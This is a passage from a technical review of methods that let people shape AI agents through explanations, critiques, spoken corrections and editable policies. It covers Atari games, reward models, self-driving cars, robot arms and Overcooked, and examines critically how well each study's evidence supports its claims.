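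EXPAND uses the copies in two ways. It applies the trainer's judgement to them as well as to the original, since an action that was good with a sharp background should still be good with a blurred one. It also adds an *invariance loss*, which penalises any change in the Q-values caused by the blur:

L_I = (1/g) Σ_i (1/|A|) Σ_a |Q(s, a) − Q(f_i(s), a)|

where g is the number of copies, |A| is the number of actions and f_i(s) is the state with the i-th blur. The total feedback loss is L_A + 0.1 × L_I.

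In the aisle with both the worker and the glare, the supervisor presses "good" and draws a box around the worker. With invented Q-values, one blurred copy might give these results:

| | Stop | Drive on | Turn round |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original image | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.40 |
| Everything but the worker blurred | 0.40 | 0.70 | 0.40 |
| Difference | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0 |

On the original image, the robot already scores stopping highest, so the advantage loss is zero and feedback of "good" with no explanation would correct nothing. On the blurred copy, it scores driving on above stopping, so the advantage loss is 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30. The invariance loss is (0.50 + 0.20 + 0)/3, or about 0.23. Both losses push the network to stop for the worker whether or not the glare is visible.

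EXPAND blurs parts of the screen to train a policy not to respond to them. In their slides, Guan and colleagues call this the inverse of explanation by perturbation, such as Greydanus's saliency method, which blurs parts of the screen to find out what a policy responds to.

### What the experiments with EXPAND found

Guan's team tested EXPAND on four Atari games and Pixel-Taxi, a grid game in which a taxi must deliver the right passenger. In the main experiments, programs served as the trainers. Agents already trained on each game judged the actions, and hand-written rules marked the objects, such as the ball and both paddles in *Pong*.

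In Pixel-Taxi and *Pong*, EXPAND came close to the best possible policy with about 35 per cent fewer samples, both of play and of feedback, than the methods it was compared with. In a shortened version of *Enduro*, it needed about 80,000 steps to reach a score that a method derived from TAMER reached in 120,000. But in the first room of *Montezuma's Revenge*, it did no better than the same learner given judgements without marks.

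Extra training images alone don't explain the gain, since blurring whole images or cropping them at random didn't help and made the agent worse in some games. How the agent used the trainer's boxes also mattered a lot. A rival method, Attention-Align, penalised differences between the boxes and a map of the agent's attention. It failed to learn a usable policy in any of the five games, possibly because matching the boxes interfered with the pursuit of reward. Making an agent's explanation look like the trainer's may therefore be a poor way to make it act for the trainer's reasons.

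In the only experiment with real people, three graduate students trained agents on *Enduro* for up to 30 minutes. They gave an average of 2,026 judgements when they included reasons and 2,405 when they didn't, and the agents that received reasons played better. Guan's team conclude that marking objects takes the trainer little extra effort. This is encouraging, but three students and one game can't show how other people would cope. An average of 2,026 judgements in 30 minutes is also more than one a second, so the figures may be counts of the images to which the program applied a key press, rather than of the trainer's decisions.

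A more basic limit is that the simulated trainers wanted what the game already rewarded. The results show that reasons help an agent learn the same task faster, but not that a person can use reasons to make an agent do something the reward leaves out, which the team's own examples require. In one, a passenger wants a robot taxi to slow down while they drink coffee, and in another, a person doesn't want a robot vacuum running during an online meeting.

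The boxes can also train the robot to ignore things that matter. EXPAND treats everything outside them as irrelevant, so if the supervisor marks the worker but forgets the forklift behind, the robot is trained to ignore the forklift in that scene. The invariance loss also covers every action, including those the supervisor wasn't judging. An obstacle behind the robot may not affect whether it should stop, but it matters a great deal if the robot considers reversing. Blurring may also fail to remove glare, because a broad bright patch stays bright, and the robot might go on reacting to it.

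A box also identifies an object without showing how it should affect the robot's actions. A supervisor can draw a box around a worker, but can't use it to indicate that the robot should stop only within two metres of the worker, or that it should have kept going because the aisle was empty. People need words to express these conditions, and they can also give them as rules in ordinary language before the agent starts work.

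### Written critiques and the models that learn from them

The largest recent effort to learn from people's reasons is in language models. Developers commonly train these with a *reward model*, a program that evaluates the language model's answers and supplies the reward. A reward model learns from people's choices between pairs of answers. Newer reward models write a critique of both answers before choosing one, but their training usually rewards only the choice.

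This lets a reward model pick the better of two answers for a bad reason, the same fault as in the robot that stopped for glare. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback*, describe a model that preferred the better of two answers about the French Revolution because of its structure, while the human critic had objected to historical errors in the other. They compared models' critiques with human ones and found that when Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro chose correctly, its critique was flawed 26 per cent of the time. For one smaller model built for judging, the figure was 44 per cent.

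Their remedy is to reward the reasons too. During training, a model receives 0 for a wrong choice, 1 for a right choice, and a bonus if its main arguments sufficiently match those of the human critic, as measured by a second language model. The human text is essential to this step. On 49 critiques the team had labelled by hand, the small model GPT-5 mini was right 86 per cent of the time when it compared a critique with the human one, but only 49 per cent when it judged the critique without that reference.

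The bonus improved results on all seven of the team's tests. The paper reports an average of 64.8 per cent, compared with 61.6 without the bonus, but its seven scores average 63.4, so the gain is 1.8 points rather than 3.2. Wang and colleagues also used the reward model to train a language model. Four other language models judged its answers and, on average, preferred them in 52 per cent of comparisons, against 39 per cent for a model trained without human critiques.

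Written critiques are expensive, and most collections of human choices don't include any. Wang's team therefore trained another model to predict the bonus where no critique existed. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, object that this reduces each critique to a number and discards most of its content. They use 12,000 human critiques to train a program that writes a checklist of points a good critique should cover, and then apply it to another 48,000 pairs of answers that came with only a choice. A checker marks each point as covered, missing or wrong, and the score is

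2m / (2m + u + 2e)

where m points are covered, u are missing and e are wrong. A critique that covers three points, omits one and gets one wrong scores 6/9, or 0.67. If all the reward model's attempts at a pair choose the wrong answer, it gets the checklist and its marks, without the right choice, and tries again. The reasons therefore guide the next attempt as well as scoring the last one.

With a small model, this raised the average over seven tests from 65.9 per cent to 69.2. In the same comparison, the method of Wang's team reached 66.3 per cent, barely more than training on choices alone, and with a larger model it did slightly worse than training on choices alone. Human reasons seem to help, but much depends on the training method. Li and colleagues also trained language models with the different reward models. On a test of following instructions, training with the choice-only reward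 model lowered the score from 84.8 to 83.7, while training with their own raised it to 87.1.

In both projects, the critique affects the policy indirectly, through the reward model. Li's team also describe more direct methods. ILF (2023) uses feedback to produce improved answers and trains the model on those. Critique-GRPO (2026) trains the model on both its first attempt and the attempt revised after a critique. MulFeRL (2026) uses verbal feedback only when an attempt fails, and rewards progress that an automatic check confirms.

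People who critique written answers can take their time, unlike someone standing next to a moving robot. They also comment on one pair of answers at a time, while the tests measure average quality over thousands. If a critic wrote that replies to grieving people were too brisk, a higher average wouldn't show that those replies had become gentler.

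## Advice in ordinary language for vehicles and robots

A driving instructor can tell a learner to slow down on wet roads before the learner has ever driven on one. Between 2018 and 2020, a group led from the University of California, Berkeley, built three driving models that learned by imitating recordings of human drivers and used sentences in different ways. The 2018 model wrote explanations of its driving, the 2019 model took advice about what to do in the next few seconds, and the 2020 model learned general rules linking what it saw to what it should do.

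### A car that explains its driving

Kim, Rohrbach and colleagues (2018), in *Textual Explanations for Self-Driving Vehicles*, began with a network that turns dashcam video into an acceleration and a change of course. The network divides each picture into regions and describes region i with a list of numbers, x_i. It then gives each region an *attention* weight α_i, with all the weights adding up to 1, and drives by the weighted sum:

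y = Σ_i α_i x_i

A region with a weight near zero adds almost nothing to this sum, so the weights show which regions the controller is using.

A second network writes what the car is doing and why, for example that it is slowing down because the light is red. Without any constraint, this network could pick a reason that suits the scene but had no part in the driving. Kim and colleagues call such text a *rationalisation*. They call it an *introspective* explanation if it draws on the regions that the controller attended to. One way they achieved this was to penalise the difference between the two networks' attention maps:

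L = λ Σ_i α_i^c (log α_i^c − log α_i^j)

Here α^c is the controller's map, α^j is the writer's, and λ scales the penalty, which is zero when the maps match. In one clip, the controller was attending to a slow vehicle ahead. The introspective model generated an explanation that cited this vehicle, while the rationalising model generated one that described the car as turning right.

The training text came from people who watched 77 hours of driving and wrote, as a driving instructor might, what each driver did and why, though they were guessing at the reasons. Judges later rated the models' explanations for 250 clips. They accepted 66.0 per cent of those from the model with the penalty and 64.0 per cent of the rationalisations, a difference of five clips. The judges could check only whether a reason fitted the video, so they would have accepted a rationalisation that happened to fit.

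Passengers cannot correct the car in this design. The controller chooses its action before the system generates the text, so a passenger who spots a wrong reason has no way to enter the right one.

### Advice for the next 20 seconds

In *Grounding Human-to-Vehicle Advice for Self-driving Vehicles*, Kim, Misu and colleagues (2019) added an input for sentences to a driving model. They collected 5,675 clips of about 20 seconds each and asked people to describe what the driver was doing and what the driver should pay attention to. The researchers turned the descriptions of the driver's actions into instructions, such as "Go straight and stop at an intersection", and the descriptions of what needed attention into advice about the scene, such as "there is a pedestrian crossing".

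A language network converts the advice into a list of numbers, u, and multiplies it entry by entry with the description of each region:

z_i = x_i ⊙ u

Advice about pedestrians can therefore strengthen the features that pedestrians produce, wherever they appear in the image. This changes the attention map as well as the speed and steering, and the passenger can check the map to see whether the advice has had an effect.

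The researchers compared the model's speed and steering with the human driver's. Without advice, the median errors were 3.98 km/h in speed and 3.92 degrees in steering wheel angle. Advice about the scene reduced them to 3.28 km/h and 3.78 degrees. Instructions reduced the steering error further, to 3.53 degrees, but raised the speed error to 4.25 km/h, which is worse than without advice. The paper nevertheless states that all the advised models did better.

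These gains probably overstate how useful a passenger's advice would be. The people who wrote the descriptions had watched the whole clip, so "stop at an intersection" reveals part of what the model has to predict. The advice also always agreed with the recording, so the experiment can't show whether the car would follow a passenger who wanted something the recorded driver didn't do.

Kim and colleagues also tried to give advice a lasting effect by training the model so that its attention without advice resembled its attention with advice. When they tested it without advice, this training lowered the median speed error from 3.55 to 3.36 km/h. The model had learned to attend generally to the things people mention, but it could not store an individual passenger's preference, such as gentle driving for someone who gets carsick. The researchers considered the design best suited to short, turn-by-turn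 advice.

### From "the road is wet" to a path

Kim, Moon and colleagues (2020), in *Advisable Learning for Self-driving Vehicles by Internalizing Observation-to-Action Rules*, put text in the middle of the driving process. On a wet road, their model works as follows:

1. The *visual encoder* labels the parts of the picture as road, car, pedestrian and so on, and finds the outline of each object. It averages the features within each outline, so that attention falls on whole objects instead of blurred patches.
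2. The *observation generator* writes down what matters for driving: "The road is wet."
3. The *observation-to-action module* works like a translation program and turns that sentence into a command: "Slow down."
4. The *controller* combines the command with the picture, by the same multiplication as in the 2019 model. It predicts the car's speed and where the car should be at every half second for the next three seconds. Other software converts this path into steering, braking and acceleration.

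A person can add a lasting rule at step 3. For example, "If the road is wet, slow down" becomes a training pair, with the observation ("the road is wet") as the input and the command ("slow down") as the output. The module can learn from a different dataset than the rest of the model, so an instructor could in principle add rules without recording any driving. A person can also use switches to temporarily replace the car's observation or command with their own.

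The pairs used in the experiments came from the descriptions collected for the 2018 model, not from a handwritten list of rules. The stated reasons served as observations and the drivers' actions as commands. The module learned to follow "the light is red" with "the car is stopped" because observers had often written the two together. A rule that contradicted such a pattern would need enough examples to outweigh it. It would also depend on step 2. An instructor could teach the car to slow down for a toy on the pavement, but the rule would do nothing unless the car's observations included toys.

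Kim and colleagues write that a "key requirement of an advisable driving model is its explainability," because users need some acknowledgement that the car is following their advice. The two sentences also help locate a fault. A missing observation points to step 2, and a wrong command after a correct observation points to step 3. If both sentences are right, the fault is in the controller, which also receives the picture and might give the command too little weight.

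To measure driving accuracy, the researchers compared the predicted path with the one the human driver took:

ADE = (1/6) Σ_j ‖p_j − p̂_j‖

This *average displacement error* is the mean distance between the real position p_j and the predicted position p̂_j over the six points, which are spaced half a second apart. The table gives the median error in metres, with and without the car's current speed as an input.

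| Model | Without current speed | With current speed |
|---|---|---|
| Attention, no commands | 2.22 | not reported |
| Four fixed commands, such as "turn" or "merge" | 2.28 | 1.35 |
| Commands in ordinary language | 2.11 | 1.35 |
| Fixed commands plus learned rules | 2.14 | 0.81 |
| The same, with the object-based encoder | 1.93 | 0.65 |

Adding the rules to the fixed commands reduced the error by 40 per cent when the controller received the car's speed as input, but by only 6 per cent when it didn't. The error measures how much the controller's predictions differed from recorded drives. A bad prediction doesn't move the car in a recording, so the controller never has to recover from its own mistakes.

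### What 20 people saw in the simulator

In CARLA, an open-source driving simulator, the model's decisions control the car. Kim and colleagues tested the 2020 model there at a red light, at a red light in heavy rain, and at a stop marking on the road. It failed to stop in the rain and at the marking. When the researchers then gave it the advice "the light is red" or "there is a stop sign", it failed less often.

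This is fairly good evidence that the model's sentences affect its driving, since only the text changed. But the advice supplied an observation that the car had apparently missed, and it held only for that moment, so this doesn't test lasting rules. Teaching the car "if the light is red, stop" would probably not have helped in the rain, because the rule has no effect until the car reports a red light.

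The *Supplemental Material* by Kim, Moon and colleagues (2020) describes how the team then measured trust. They recruited 20 people online who knew US driving rules. Ten watched only the car's behaviour. The other ten also saw its attention map and written explanations, and watched it before and after it received advice. Participants described why the system had failed, rated their confidence in that answer, and rated their trust in the car from 1 to 5. Explanations raised trust slightly, and seeing the car accept advice raised it significantly more.

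DARPA's statement that advisability improves trust "beyond explanations alone" is based on this result. The statement is fair, but the result comes from ten people who gave no advice themselves. They watched a car fail, heard that someone had advised it, and watched it do better. The improvement alone could have raised their trust, even if it had come from replacing a faulty camera. To separate the effect of the advice from the effect of the improvement, the study would have needed a group that saw the same improvement without any advice.

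In a presentation for DARPA, Turek also credits advice from textual rules with making self-driving cars safer. The simulator test doesn't support this, because the advice that reduced the failures was a remark about the current scene, and a handful of simulated stops is weak evidence about safety on real roads.

Trust also doesn't show that the advice was any good. The researchers supplied correct advice, and a car that stops when told "the light is red" might also drive on when a passenger wrongly says "the light is green". Viewers who had seen only the first case would have no reason to expect the second. A better experiment would give the car correct, mistaken and irrelevant advice, count the failures in each condition, and check whether people's trust fell when it should.

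### Coaching a car by voice

The Berkeley models imitate drivers, but people can also talk to a car while it learns from rewards. Wang, Zhang and Yang (2022), in *Incorporating Voice Instructions in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Self-Driving Cars*, asked six people to comment on videos of simulated driving as if they were coaching a learner. The researchers sorted the comments by what each should do to the agent:

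| What the coach says | What changes |
|---|---|
| "Take left, take left, left." | The steering is set to −0.2 |
| "Go go, a bit faster." | The throttle goes up by 0.15 |
| "Yeah, you are doing well." | The agent receives a reward of 30 |
| "What are you doing?" | The agent receives a reward of −30 |

Commands replace the agent's current action. Praise and blame change the rewards recorded for its earlier steps, and later training uses the changed rewards. This live coaching made the agent learn much faster in the CARLA driving simulator.

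The scheme makes little use of reasons, however. The researchers list "There's a stop sign so we have to stop" both as an example of causal reasoning, a category with no effect on the agent, and as a command to stop, which applies the brake fully. The car stops, but the command doesn't connect the braking to the sign, so the agent has to learn that connection from many similar stops.

### Correcting a robot's next movement

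Corrections to robot arms have followed a similar course, with one useful addition: the robot's intended movement appears in words before the person replies. In *RT-H* (Belkhale, Ding and colleagues, 2024), a vision-language model looks at the scene o and the task g, such as "close the pistachio jar", and first picks a phrase z, such as "move arm forward". It then uses the phrase to choose the detailed movement a:

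π(a, z | o, g) = π_h(z | o, g) π_l(a | o, g, z)

The system can display the phrase on a screen. If the phrase is wrong, the person presses a key and types another, such as "move arm left", which immediately replaces z. The scene and the task still shape the movement, so "left" can mean bringing a packet over a bowl in one task and lining up a lid with a jar in another.

To make the correction last, the system saves the typed phrases and camera images from successful episodes and uses them to retrain the part that picks phrases. It doesn't need new examples of detailed movements, because the robot could already carry out the corrected phrases. With 30 corrected episodes for each of eight tasks, average success rose from 40 to 63 per cent. Belkhale and colleagues also trained an older model, RT-2, on the same number of corrections given by remote control, and its success fell from 25 to 13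 per cent. They suspect that the remote-controlled movements differed too much from those RT-2 had already learned.

The robot got worse at one task, in which it would grasp a packet of oatmeal and then keep choosing "close gripper" instead of lifting it, perhaps because that phrase was too common among the corrections. Because the researchers could read the phrase, they could tell where the robot was stuck and suggest a remedy, "move arm up".

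*Yell At Your Robot* (Shi, Hu and colleagues, 2024) used spoken corrections for longer jobs: packing a bag, making trail mix and cleaning a plate with two arms. One policy issues instructions in words and another carries them out. The user can say "stop" and then give a correction, such as "use the sponge to open the bag wider", which temporarily replaces the first policy's instruction. The system stores the correction with the camera images, including those from the two seconds before the interruption to allow for the user's reaction time.

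Retraining on these records taught the robot to generate such corrections itself. While packing, for example, it began to generate instructions to open the gripper wider before trying again. Live corrections raised success at the stages of the three jobs by 15 to 50 percentage points. After retraining, the robot did 15 to 45 points better than at the start without any human help.

Encouragingly, the people who gave the corrections had no background in computer science or robotics. But operators like them had also recorded the robot's original demonstrations, so they may have known much better than a new user what it could do. That knowledge matters because the policy that moves the arms stays fixed, and a correction can only trigger skills the policy already has. The robot was still far from perfect even when a person corrected it throughout, and Shi and colleagues concluded that further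 progress would require better basic skills. Physical Intelligence's π0.7 later learned from step-by-step instructions in the same way.

### Which failures one sentence can fix

Retraining takes time, and the person standing next to a robot may not be able to do it. Kwon, Ortega-Kral and colleagues therefore asked in *What Can One Sentence Fix?* (2026) how much a single sentence could achieve without any change to the policy. They first sorted the failures of two vision-language-action models on 90 simulated tasks with unfamiliar instructions.

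| What went wrong | OpenVLA-OFT | π0.5 | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Misunderstood the task | 47% | 50% | Takes "the middle bowl" to mean the middle of the image, not of the row |
| Picked the wrong object | 25% | 22% | Asked for the milk, takes a can |
| Misjudged a movement | 23% | 22% | Stops a few centimetres short of a good grasp |
| Lost track of the plan | 5% | 7% | Finishes the first part and abandons the second |

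Their method addresses only misjudged movements. A person watches a failed attempt and writes something like "Move down more in 1 to 2 seconds". A language model converts this into a direction, a size and a time window, and the system adds the resulting push δ_t to the robot's own action a_t:

a_t′ = a_t + δ_t

The robot repeats the same push on later attempts. After Kwon and colleagues moved the base of a real robot arm, it picked and placed a familiar object in 10 of 30 trials. When it was given one sentence of advice for each failing set of ten trials, it succeeded in all 30. With a new object, successes rose from 2 to 24 out of 30. The robot still failed every trial of folding a shirt and stacking boxes, as the researchers had expected, because it had lost track of the plan and a push couldn't restore it.

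A correction that fixes failed attempts can also make successful ones fail. In one simulated task, the robot had to put a mug in a microwave and close the door. It succeeded in 41 of 50 attempts without help. When the researchers applied the correction to all 50, it fixed five of the nine failures but made eight of the successful attempts fail, leaving 38 successes. Most of their simulated results don't show this kind of harm because they applied the correction only after a failure.

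The researchers wrote all the corrections themselves, so the study doesn't show how well other people would judge the size and timing of a push. It does show that where the words enter the system matters a lot. It would be easy to say "the other bowl" to a robot that had picked the wrong one, but this method can express only movements. The robot also learns nothing from a correction, so a new task or another move of the base requires a new one.

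### Do current driving models act on their own reasons?

Current driving models often write their reasoning before they choose a path, as the 2020 Berkeley model did. A passenger who disputes a stated reason can change the driving only if the path depends on that text. *Beyond Textual Chain-of-Thought* (2026), a survey of such models, describes some systems that produce the text and the path separately from the same visual features, partly because long reasoning is too slow for real-time driving. In these systems, as in the 2018 design, the explanation is only an output.

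Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, tested four models whose reasoning comes before the path. They edited a model's reasoning, left the camera images alone, and let it choose a path again. For example, they replaced a sentence about stopping for a pedestrian with one stating that the way was clear. Since any change of wording can shift the path a little, they subtracted the effect of a paraphrase with the same meaning:

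Δ = D(path after the edit, original path) − D(path after the paraphrase, original path)

D is the distance between two paths. If reversing the meaning moved the path by 0.5 metres and a paraphrase moved it by 0.4, only 0.1 metres would be due to the meaning. In all four models, changing the meaning had a small effect compared with blanking the cameras. The researchers also edited the images to erase objects that the models had named as reasons. Overall, they concluded that the models' reasoning was only weakly connected to their driving.

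Blanking the cameras is such a drastic change that the effect of almost any other change would look small in comparison. It may also be sensible for a car not to act on a false sentence. If the text states that the way is clear but the camera shows a pedestrian, the car should rely on the camera. But a car that gives little weight to its own reasoning would probably also give little weight to a passenger's correction of that reasoning, even when the passenger is right.

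Another test gave a different result for one of the same models, Alpamayo 1.5. *Drive the Thoughts* (2026) reports that on a benchmark called VLADriveBench, Alpamayo's reasoning does influence its actions in CARLA, while the reasoning of another model, ORION, has no effect. The ORION result is unsurprising because its planner uses an internal signal, not the written text. The results for Alpamayo may differ because of how they were measured. VLADriveBench records whether the car accelerates, keeps its speed or slows down, and a small change in the path could be enough to change the category. Small differences can also build up in a simulator, but not in a single predicted path.

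A model can also describe a scene correctly but still drive badly. Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026), in *CausalDriveBench*, asked 13 models which things in a scene affected the car, and what would happen if something changed, such as a green light turning red. The best model answered 70.6 per cent of the questions correctly, and four did worse than chance. The researchers also compared the models' paths with reference paths for the changed scenes. Models that answered more questions correctly were no better at choosing the path. This comparison can't show whether any one model uses its own reasoning when it drives, but it does mean that a model's answers are a poor guide to how well it will drive.

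Training can somewhat strengthen the connection between a model's reasoning and its driving. Gammelli and Pavone (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish reasoning that improves driving from reasoning that is faithful. Training for faithfulness improved their measure of it by 4 per cent over the best existing alignment method, and by 18 per cent over training that only reduced path errors, while the car drove about as well.

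## Letting people edit the policy or plan that an agent shows

Correcting a driving model's written reasons achieves little if the car's path hardly depends on them. Designers can avoid this by showing people the policy itself, such as a decision tree that picks every action. A person can then edit a branch to change what the agent does next, without retraining the agent.

The advice is grounded from the start because the agent's software can already evaluate every condition in the tree. But a policy small enough for people to read may perform worse than a neural network.

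Many agents built on large language models also let people edit a written plan before the agent starts work. A plan in plain sentences is easier to read than a tree, but the agent still has to interpret it, so an edit has no effect if the agent strays from the plan.

### Training a tree small enough to read

In the version of Overcooked-AI used by Paleja and colleagues, the agent works from 13 yes-or-no facts about the pots, the counters and what each cook is holding. Each action is a whole task, such as "get an onion", and a path-finding program works out the individual moves. This keeps the tree short, since it doesn't have to specify every turn left or right.

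Reinforcement learning improves a policy through many small adjustments, but a yes-or-no question can't change by a small amount. The researchers therefore start with *soft* splits. A soft split sends a fraction y of the decision down one branch and the rest down the other:

y = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(w · x − b)))

Here x is the list of facts about the kitchen, w holds a weight for each fact, b is a threshold and α sets how sharp the split is. Suppose the agent's hands are empty and there is an onion on the counter. If these two facts have weights of 2 and 0.5, and b and α are both 1, then w · x − b is 1.5 and y is about 0.82, so 82 per cent of the decision follows one branch and 18 per cent the other. A person would struggle to read such a tree because each question mixes several facts and every leaf, or end point, influences the action.

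To make the split *hard*, the program keeps one fact per question and turns the fraction into a yes or a no. If it keeps "hands empty", the sum is 2 − 1 = 1, which is above zero, so the answer is yes and the whole decision follows one branch. A hard answer gives the learning algorithm no slope to follow, so during training the program uses the hard answer to choose actions but calculates its adjustments as if the split were still soft. The result is an ordinary decision tree, and the agent acts using exactly the tree that people see.

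Each leaf lists actions with probabilities, so the agent's choices are still partly random, though training penalises lists that spread the probability widely. Paleja's team also tried leaves with a single action, which are easier to read, but those trees didn't learn to play as well.

Larger trees learned better than smaller ones, so the researchers trained trees with 256 leaves and pruned them afterwards. The pruning program works down from the top and keeps track of which answers are still possible. If an earlier question has established that an onion is on the counter, a later question about the same onion has only one possible answer. The program deletes that question and the branch the agent could never reach, which leaves the agent's behaviour unchanged. After pruning, the trees had two leaves for one kitchen and three for the other.

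### What one edit changes

Here is an invented tree with two leaves, for a kitchen where the human does the serving:

```
Is the agent holding anything?
├─ no  → get an onion from the dispenser (90%), wait (10%)
└─ yes → put it in the pot (100%)
```

A player who wants the agent to use the counter can add a question:

```
Is the agent holding anything?
├─ no  → Is there an onion on the counter?
│        ├─ yes → take the onion from the counter (100%)
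│        └─ no  → get an onion from the dispenser (90%), wait (10%)
└─ yes → put it in the pot (100%)
```

The edit changes the agent's choice only when its hands are empty and there is an onion on the counter. In every other situation the agent follows the same rule as before, which is hard to guarantee when feedback retrains a network. The new rule can still go wrong when the player puts an onion down for a moment to free their hands, because the agent will take it. The tree also shows that the agent keeps collecting onions when the pots are full, an older fault that the edit doesn't fix.

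In the real interface, players could add or delete questions, change which fact a question was about, and change the actions in a leaf or their probabilities, with no time limit. A tree could be at most four questions deep, which allows up to 16 leaves. Players could use only the facts the agent already had, so they couldn't, for example, write a rule about where their partner was standing.

### Fifty players in two kitchens

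Paleja's team tested the editor with 50 people aged 18 to 32, most of them engineering students, and randomly assigned ten to each of five groups. In the *Forced Coordination* kitchen, a barrier separates the two cooks, so they have to pass things across. In *Optional Collaboration*, each can work alone, but soups that mix onions and tomatoes earn more, and the cooks make these most easily by sharing ingredients. Everyone played four rounds in each kitchen and tried to score as high as possible in the last.

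| Group | Agent | What happened between rounds |
|---|---|---|
| Edit | Tree | The player edited the tree |
| Retrain | Tree | A program retrained the tree on the player's recent games for five minutes, then showed it to the player |
| View | Tree | The player looked at the tree, which never changed |
| Hidden | The same tree | The player had a short break |
| Network | Neural network | The player had a short break |

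With the simulated partners from training, the network started out ahead of the tree, averaging 403 points to 315 in Forced Coordination and 295 to 171 in Optional Collaboration.

The main analysis compared each player's best score over the four rounds. In the table, p is the probability of a difference at least this large if the groups were really alike.

| Comparison | Forced Coordination | Optional Collaboration |
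|---|---|---|
| View and hidden | No significant difference | No significant difference |
| Edit and view | No significant difference | Edit higher, p < 0.05 |
| Edit and retrain | No significant difference | Edit higher, p < 0.05 |
| Network and edit | Network higher, p < 0.001 | No significant difference |
| Network and view | Network higher, p < 0.01 | Network higher, p < 0.001 |

Seeing the tree therefore did not measurably raise scores. Editing it helped in one kitchen, where the tree initially scored lower than the network but players narrowed the gap until it was no longer significant. In Forced Coordination, the network group outscored every other group, although several people who edited the tree scored higher in the third and fourth rounds than anyone in the network group.

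Only the edit and retrain groups improved significantly from the first round to the last, and only in Optional Collaboration. No group there came near the 408 points that two scripted cooks had scored by sharing ingredients. That is a high standard for a pair with one human player, but the gap shows how far the learned agents fell short.

Players' opinions of their teammate mostly followed its performance. In Optional Collaboration, the edit group rated the teamwork as more fluent than the retrain and hidden groups did, and their ratings didn't differ significantly from those of the network group.

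### How much the kitchen study can support

The result for editing is weaker in the last round, whose score players had been told to maximise. Editors in Optional Collaboration still did significantly better than people who only viewed the tree, but no longer better than the retrain or hidden groups. Taking the best of four rounds also favours groups whose scores vary more. If scores follow a bell curve, the best of four is on average about one standard deviation above the mean. Someone who tries a different tree each round may get one good score by luck, while a player with a fixed teammate has less variation to benefit from.

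With ten people in each group, the study could also miss large effects. A simple comparison of two groups this size has an 80 per cent chance of detecting a difference only if the difference is at least about 1.3 standard deviations. So the lack of a significant difference between the editors and the network group in Optional Collaboration doesn't show that they did equally well. Viewing the tree might also have had a modest benefit that the study didn't detect. But the trees had only two or three leaves, and a player may learn that much just by watching the agent. A larger policy would give viewers more to learn but would also take longer to read.

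The comparison with the network also doesn't isolate how much a readable policy reduces performance. The tree trained with one partner, while the network trained with 96 saved policies of varying skill, a method known as Fictitious Co-Play. Some of the network's lead may come from this more varied training. To find out, researchers would have to train both kinds of policy with the same partners.

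Players differed widely in how usable they found the editor. Its usability score averaged 58 with a standard deviation of 28, and some players rated it above 75 while others rated it below 35. In Optional Collaboration, people who already knew about decision trees improved more. Paleja and colleagues suggest that ordinary language might be easier to use than a tree editor, and that the program could check an edited tree for mistakes or simulate it before the next round. Simulation seems especially worthwhile because it would let a player see the agent get stuck at a full pot without having to play a game first.

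### Policies built from named concepts

A tree is hard to edit if its tests are hard to understand. In *Interpret Policies in Deep Reinforcement Learning using SILVER with RL-Guided Labeling*, Qian and Zhao (2026) fitted surrogate trees to agents that play Atari games. One path through a tree tests whether feature 12 is at most 14,173.283, then whether feature 4 is at most 2,304.729, then whether feature 2 is at most 6,694.608, and ends at action 7. A person can follow this path but couldn't tell from it which number to change to keep Ms Pac-Man away from a ghost.

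A *concept bottleneck* addresses the naming problem. The agent first converts what it sees into concepts that people understand and then chooses its action from those alone. Delfosse, Sztwiertnia and colleagues (2024), in *Interpretable Concept Bottlenecks to Align Reinforcement Learning Agents*, built game-playing agents this way and called them SCoBots. A SCoBot works in three stages:

1. It lists the objects on the screen and their properties, such as position, size and colour.
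2. Fixed formulas turn these into relations, such as the distance between the ball and the player's paddle.
3. A decision tree chooses the action from the relations and, if needed, the properties.

The researchers train a small neural network for the third stage and then convert it into a tree. The tree plays the game itself, so the reader sees the rules that choose the agent's actions.

This design helped the researchers find and correct a previously unreported fault in how agents learn to play *Pong*. The computer opponent's paddle always follows the ball, so an agent can do well by watching the opponent instead of the ball. Ordinary networks trained on the game scored highly, and maps of what they responded to looked sensible, but they couldn't catch the ball when the researchers made the opponent invisible. With a SCoBot, a person can delete the distance between the two paddles from the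 list of relations, and the agent then learns to play from the ball's position.

People can also use the concepts to write extra rewards, such as a penalty that grows with the distance between the paddle and the ball. In *Kangaroo*, another game in which agents can learn to pursue the wrong goal, guided SCoBots scored 100 per cent for level completion. Across nine games, SCoBots did about as well as ordinary networks or better.

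However, the researchers supplied the guidance themselves, and in the main experiments they gave the agents ready-made descriptions of the objects on the screen. A robot would have to recognise objects through a camera. *Interpretable end-to-end Neurosymbolic Reinforcement Learning agents* (2024) partly addresses this by adding an object detector that learns without labelled examples. Its agents choose actions using a set of written rules.

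A concept-based policy gives people several places to intervene. For the warehouse robot that stops for glare, they might look like this:

| Change | Example | How long it lasts |
|---|---|---|
| Correct a concept | Set "person nearby" to yes when the detector misses someone | Until the detector's next reading |
| Remove a concept | Stop the policy from using "glare on the floor" | Permanently, once the robot has learned to do without it |
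| Edit a rule | Change "person nearby: slow down" to "person nearby: stop" | Permanently, and at once |

Removing a concept works only if the remaining concepts don't provide the same information. If people remove "glare", a robot might learn to use "near the packing tables", where glare is common, and behave much as before.

### Which concepts should a policy use?

More concepts give a person more to edit but also more to read, so someone has to choose which ones to include. Raman, Milani and Fang (2026) automate this choice in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*. Their principle is to keep a concept if, without it, the agent would confuse situations that call for different actions.

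In their example, an agent moves around a loop of four squares and earns a point for each step it starts on square 1 or 3. An agent whose only input is whether its square's number is even can play perfectly by staying on odd squares and leaving even ones. An agent whose only input is whether the number is divisible by three can't distinguish square 1 from squares 2 and 4, so it leaves square 1 when it should stay. The first agent's expected return is 9.5 and the second's is 9.1. Both concepts are easy to understand, but only the first separates the squares where the agent should stay from those it should leave.

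The method measures how different two states are by the largest gap between their Q-values:

D(s, s′) = max_a |Q(s, a) − Q(s′, a)|

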